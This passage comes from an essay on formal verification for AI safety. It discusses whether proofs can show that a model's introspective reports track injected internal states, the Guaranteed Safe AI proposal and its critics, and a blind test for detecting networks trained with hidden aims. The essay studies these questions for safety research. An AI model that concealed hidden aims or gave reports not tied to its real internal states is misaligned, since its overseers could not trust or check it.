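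If the prompt is fixed and the model answers deterministically, only α varies for each concept. Fifty concepts would need fifty queries, each with one varying input, though the network would be far larger than today's verifiers can handle. But the statement is false for the models tested so far, which often miss an injection, so a better solver would only find counterexamples faster.

Even a proof for every injected vector wouldn't establish that reports track the states that arise naturally. That would require a proof covering every state the model can reach by reading text, which brings back the problem of realistic inputs. The proof would also have to compare pairs of runs with the same visible text and different internal states, to show that the report depends on the state and not on the words. Finally, it would need a definition of what it means for an answer to "name" a concept. Lindsey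 used a language model to judge this, and a proof would have to either replace that judge with a formal rule or include it.

### Proving that actions are safe instead

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes an approach that doesn't need a definition of honesty. It combines a *world model* that describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The dosing network is a small example, with the drug equation as its world model. If every action needed such a proof, people could use a system without knowing its motives. The proofs would not explain what happens inside the system, so the approach is more an alternative to model introspection than a way of achieving it.

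Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such proofs won't give strong guarantees against real-world harm. A proof about symbols applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe the world accurately. Proving that a new DNA sequence can't hurt anyone, for example, would require a far more detailed model of the human body than any that exists, and measurements that nobody can take. He also doubts that AI systems will soon remove these obstacles, because much of the missing information has to come from observing the world.

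Nora Ammann replied to criticisms of this kind in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Supporters of the approach don't claim a world model has to be complete. It can give ranges instead of exact predictions and cover one narrow use. For instance, a dosing system doesn't need an exact figure for how fast a patient's kidneys work if the proof covers the slowest plausible rate. A hospital could also measure the patient's blood regularly and stop the system when the drug concentration leaves the predicted range.

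That reply works well for overdoses, where a few equations describe the harm and a nurse can measure it, but much less well for a general assistant that can write to millions of people, because nobody has equations for the effects of what it writes. Dickson's objection also applies to narrow systems if the equations have the wrong structure. For example, an equation for swallowed tablets is wrong for a patient on a drip, whatever range of absorption rates it allows.

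Records from deployed systems could show how much this matters if developers published the world model and its assumptions before deployment, and investigators checked after every failure whether the assumptions had held. If false assumptions caused most of the serious failures, Dickson would be right that the proofs miss most of the danger. If such failures were rare, or monitoring caught them before they did harm, that would support Dalrymple and colleagues, at least for that kind of system.

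The question about hidden aims needs a different test. One team could train a set of small networks, give some of them a hidden aim, and keep secret which ones. Other teams, without seeing the networks, would each write a formal definition of "has a hidden aim" and use a verifier to check every network against it. A definition fails if the verifier proves that a network with a planted aim has none. If a definition kept classifying new networks correctly, including some with aims its designers hadn't anticipated, that would be the first good evidence that the property can be written down.
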